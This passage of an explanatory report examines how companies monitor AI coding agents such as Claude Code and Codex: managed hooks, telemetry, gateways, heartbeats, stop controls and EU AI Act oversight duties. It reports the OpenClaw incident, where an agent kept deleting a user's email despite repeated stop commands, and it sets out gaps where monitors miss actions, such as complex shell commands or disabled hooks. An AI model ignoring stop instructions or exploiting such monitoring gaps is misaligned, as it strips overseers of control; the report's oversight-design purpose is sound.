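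Administrators can supply managed hooks, which don't need the user's review and which users can't disable from Codex's list of hooks. But users can switch off the whole hooks feature in their own configuration, so OpenAI tells administrators to lock the feature on as well. Codex doesn't deliver the programs that managed hooks run. If device management hasn't put the monitoring program on a laptop, Codex is configured to run a program that isn't there.

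OpenAI calls the hook that runs before a tool call a guardrail because Codex can often do the same work another way. As of May 2026, the hook could intercept MCP tool calls, file edits and only simple shell commands, and it could not intercept web searches. It would have intercepted a call to `send_message`, but it might have missed a message the agent sent with a more complicated shell command.

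### Telemetry

Telemetry is a stream of records that the client sends out. Unlike a hook, it can't block a call, but it can cover more of the session. OpenAI says Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and decisions to allow or block network connections.

The next table shows what the employee can turn off through the clients' normal settings. The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's guidance from the autumn of 2026, and the Codex column follows OpenAI's guidance from May and June.

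| Monitor | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks that she set up | She can turn them all off, or delete one | She can turn off one or all |
| The company's managed hooks | She can't turn them off | She can't, if the company has also locked the hooks feature on |
| Telemetry sent to the company | She can't override it, if managed settings configure it | She may be able to change it for one session |

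The last entry for Codex is uncertain. OpenAI's example puts telemetry among the managed defaults, which users can change, but in the same guide OpenAI tells administrators to "pin" the telemetry settings with managed configuration. A company that relies on these records should check whether an employee's change to the settings takes effect.

OpenAI's guide advises companies to leave prompt text out of telemetry unless their policy explicitly allows them to store it. But the configuration OpenAI published for its own staff does record prompts, so a company that copies it without changing that setting will start storing what its employees type.

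Claude Code also sends operational data to Anthropic by default when it uses Anthropic's service, and this data feeds a usage dashboard for the organisation. Users can turn this reporting off themselves, and Anthropic explains how an administrator can turn it off for everyone. Someone missing from the dashboard may therefore have stopped using Claude Code, or may only have turned off the reporting.

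### The limits of a client-side control

A client-side control is a rule that software on the user's own machine enforces. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* calls the settings that an organisation owner sends from the web console "a client-side control, not a security boundary". For laptops under device management, Anthropic recommends delivering the settings through the device management system instead, because the operating system can then stop the user from changing them.

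Device-managed settings are therefore the better choice for a monitor on a company laptop, but they protect it only if employees don't have administrator rights. Device management software can also restore the policy on a schedule. Settings from the web console are still useful because they reach unmanaged computers and cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines, which a policy on the laptop doesn't reach. They can also prevent accidents, which may be most of the risk from ordinary staff.

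A company that uses both web console settings and a laptop policy should check which one is in force. Unless Claude Code merges the two, any setting in the web console can stop a monitoring hook or an allowlist in the laptop's policy from taking effect.

Delays in applying settings can also leave gaps in oversight. Claude Code fetches settings from the web console when it starts and then every hour. If the machine has a stored copy, Claude Code applies it immediately and keeps using it if the network fails. Otherwise, a session may open before the settings arrive, although Claude Code waits up to five seconds for them after someone signs in at startup. A change to where telemetry goes takes effect only at the next launch, so a session left open for weeks can keep reporting to the old address, or to none.

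The strictest reading of a setting can sometimes weaken oversight. When Claude Code can't read the value of a managed lock, it normally treats the lock as on. `disableAllHooks` is an exception, because treating it as on would also unload the company's monitoring hooks. Claude Code instead drops the unreadable value and shows a warning.

Managed settings for Claude Code also apply only to Claude Code. If the employee uses Codex too, the company needs a second set of controls, and another for each additional client.

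### Checking from outside the laptop

A company can depend less on the laptop by enforcing rules at the remote service, watching for a regular signal from the monitor, or requiring the client to fetch the current policy before it starts.

| Method | Effect of an outage | What it reveals about the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement at the remote service | The agent can't send mail | The content of everything that passes through |
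| Regular signal from the monitor | False alarms, while work continues | When her laptop is on |
| Refusal to start without current policy | She can't start the client | Little more than when she starts it |

Enforcement at the service is the strongest of these for the mail server. The company could run a gateway, a program that receives the agent's outgoing messages, records them and passes on the ones its rules allow. If the agent's credential works only through the gateway, these controls still apply when the employee turns off a hook. The agent needs its own credential so that the gateway can distinguish its messages from hers. The gateway doesn't cover her webmail.

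However, a gateway can fail. If the mail provider and the gateway each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the agent can send mail 99.8% of the time, so expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. The privacy risk is a bigger drawback, because the gateway holds the full text of what the agent sends, and anyone who breaks in can read it.

The client's vendor can also keep records that don't depend on a monitor on the laptop. OpenAI requires its staff to sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their activity available in its compliance logs. OpenAI also offers these logs to Enterprise and Edu customers. The logs help explain why an agent sent a message, while a mail provider's log shows only that the message was sent.

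The regular signal, usually called a heartbeat, helps a company notice that a monitor has stopped. If the monitor sends one every five minutes and the company's system raises an alarm after three are missed, the alarm comes 10 to 15 minutes after the monitor stopped. An agent can send a lot of mail in that time, so a heartbeat is better for finding gaps in monitoring than for preventing harm.

A closed laptop also stops sending heartbeats. To avoid an alarm every evening, the system should raise one only if the gateway or the vendor's records show agent activity from an employee whose monitor has stopped reporting. The heartbeat times also effectively record each employee's working hours to within five minutes, so the company should delete them after a few days and keep managers from seeing them.

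A monitor can keep sending heartbeats while recording nothing. The company can check for this by having the agent send one harmless message a day to a test address. If the message arrives but isn't in the monitor's log, the monitoring has failed.

Administrators can also set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup if it can't fetch current policy settings, except for commands that let users sign in again. The client stores this setting with the rest, so it also applies at later starts. If Anthropic's service is unreachable, nobody who depends on it for settings can start Claude Code. The added disruption may be small for a company that also gets its models from that service, since many outages would stop the agent anyway.

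The refusal applies only at startup. If an hourly refresh fails during a session, the session carries on under the old policy. Having the latest policy also doesn't prove that monitoring works, because the company's own log server could be down.

Codex's behavior is less clear. According to OpenAI's guide of June 2026, it starts without its cloud requirements if it can't load them. But *Commit graph*, a copy of the change history of Codex's code, shows that the developer alexsong-oai (2026) had already made the command-line version fail in that situation on 27 February, with another part of Codex to follow later. The guide may have been out of date, or the two sources may describe different parts of Codex, so a company should test the versions its employees use.

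### Counting sessions instead of laptops

Suppose a company has working monitors on 184 of its 200 laptops and reports coverage of 184 ÷ 200 = 92%. The other 16 laptops host 40% of the sessions with write access, in which an agent can change files or send messages. The company therefore sees only 60% of the sessions that can do the most damage. With 1,000 such sessions a week, the numbers are:

| Laptops | Number | Sessions with write access | Sessions per laptop |
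|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor | 184 | 600 | 3.3 |
| Without a monitor | 16 | 400 | 25 |
| All | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |

Laptops without a monitor average nearly eight times as many of these sessions as laptops with one. One possible explanation is that the heaviest users are programmers who administer their own machines, or people who turned the monitor off because it slowed them down.

The table also shows that the 16 laptops are the place to start. If they are equally busy, each accounts for 2.5% of the sessions, so adding monitors to four of them would raise coverage from 60% to 70%. Looking only at the 92% could make these laptops seem less urgent than they are.

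The monitors can't supply this figure alone because they don't count the sessions they miss. They would report 600 sessions, all with records, which looks like 100%. To learn that there were 1,000, the company needs an independent count, such as the client vendor's records or the mail gateway's log.

The company may see less than 60% of tool calls. If the monitors miss one call in ten during the sessions they cover, and all sessions have about the same number of calls, the company sees 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of them. The company is also less likely to see every harmful session when there are several. If three occur at random among the 1,000 sessions, the chance that the company sees all three is about 0.60³, or 22%.

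### Stopping an agent from another room

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't use her phone to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, was running on a Mac mini desktop computer.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses earlier parts of the conversation to make room. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

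At 6:00 pm the Meta AI director asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

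The evidence for this comes from Yue's own account and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the incident as a reported event and says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says that the agent wiped the inbox. Neither says how many messages she lost. This uncertainty matters for judging the damage but less for judging who had control, because a screenshot shows the agent still running commands after she had told it to stop.

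Tom's Hardware also reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, she might have been able to end the run from her phone with that word. The command would still be a poor emergency control, because a frightened person is likely to type more than the exact word that triggers it. A button that ends the process doesn't depend on wording or on whether the model follows an instruction.

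The employee could face the same problem if her scheduled task went wrong at 6:00 on a Monday morning while she was on a train. She could cancel the agent's credential from her phone, but the agent might keep its access for another hour. A switch at the company's mail gateway would be faster, and both she and someone on call in IT should be able to use it.

Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets users direct a session on their computer from another device. According to Anthropic, an organisation can turn it off, and sessions already connected then disconnect at their next hourly policy check if they run version 2.1.286 or later. A company may have good security reasons for turning it off, but doing so also removes one way for employees to stop the agent when they are away from their desks.

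The company can measure how well a stop control works by having the agent send one harmless message a minute to a test address, asking an employee to stop the agent from her phone, and counting the messages that arrive afterwards. The test should include a run that nobody at the laptop can interrupt.

### The right to switch software off and the duty to monitor

On her own computer, the employee should be able to switch off any software she likes, including a monitor. A hook runs commands on her machine, so a faulty or malicious monitor can do as much harm as a malicious mail server. Also, no employer has a duty to know what her agent does there.

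On a company laptop, the agent handles other people's messages and can make commitments on the company's behalf. The company can avoid much of the conflict by treating stopping the agent and stopping the monitor as separate choices. The employee should always be able to stop the agent or remove it together with its monitor. The company can reasonably refuse to let the agent keep write access while the monitor is off.

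When a company sends a monitor as a new hook from the web console, Claude Code comes close to making it a condition of using the client. In an interactive session, the user sees a dialog that explains what the company wants to configure, and if she rejects it, Claude Code exits. An unattended run can't show the dialog, so Claude Code applies the hook for that run and asks her in the next interactive session.

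This choice is much less free if she can't do her job without the agent. If her manager expects 40 replies to suppliers a day, she learns about the monitoring from the dialog but can't realistically refuse it. The law or an agreement with staff therefore also has to limit what the company records.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets oversight duties for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as sorting job applications, and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that answers suppliers would normally not count as high-risk, but the employee's agent probably would if she worked in recruitment and it filtered applications in her inbox.

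Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops it or has it developed. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A high-risk agent would probably not meet this requirement if its overseer could stop it only by running to another room.

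Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor how the system works and suspend its use if the system may present a risk of the kind the Act covers. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A company would find that hard if the only copy were on a laptop where an employee could delete it. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

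These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Neither article gives an employee a right to switch off a monitor or requires a company to record everything she types. The Act can also apply to the monitoring itself, because its list of high-risk purposes includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. A system that searches agent logs for security incidents may well fall outside that description. But if the company used AI to rank its employees from the same logs, it would probably be deploying a high-risk system, even though the mail agent was not one.
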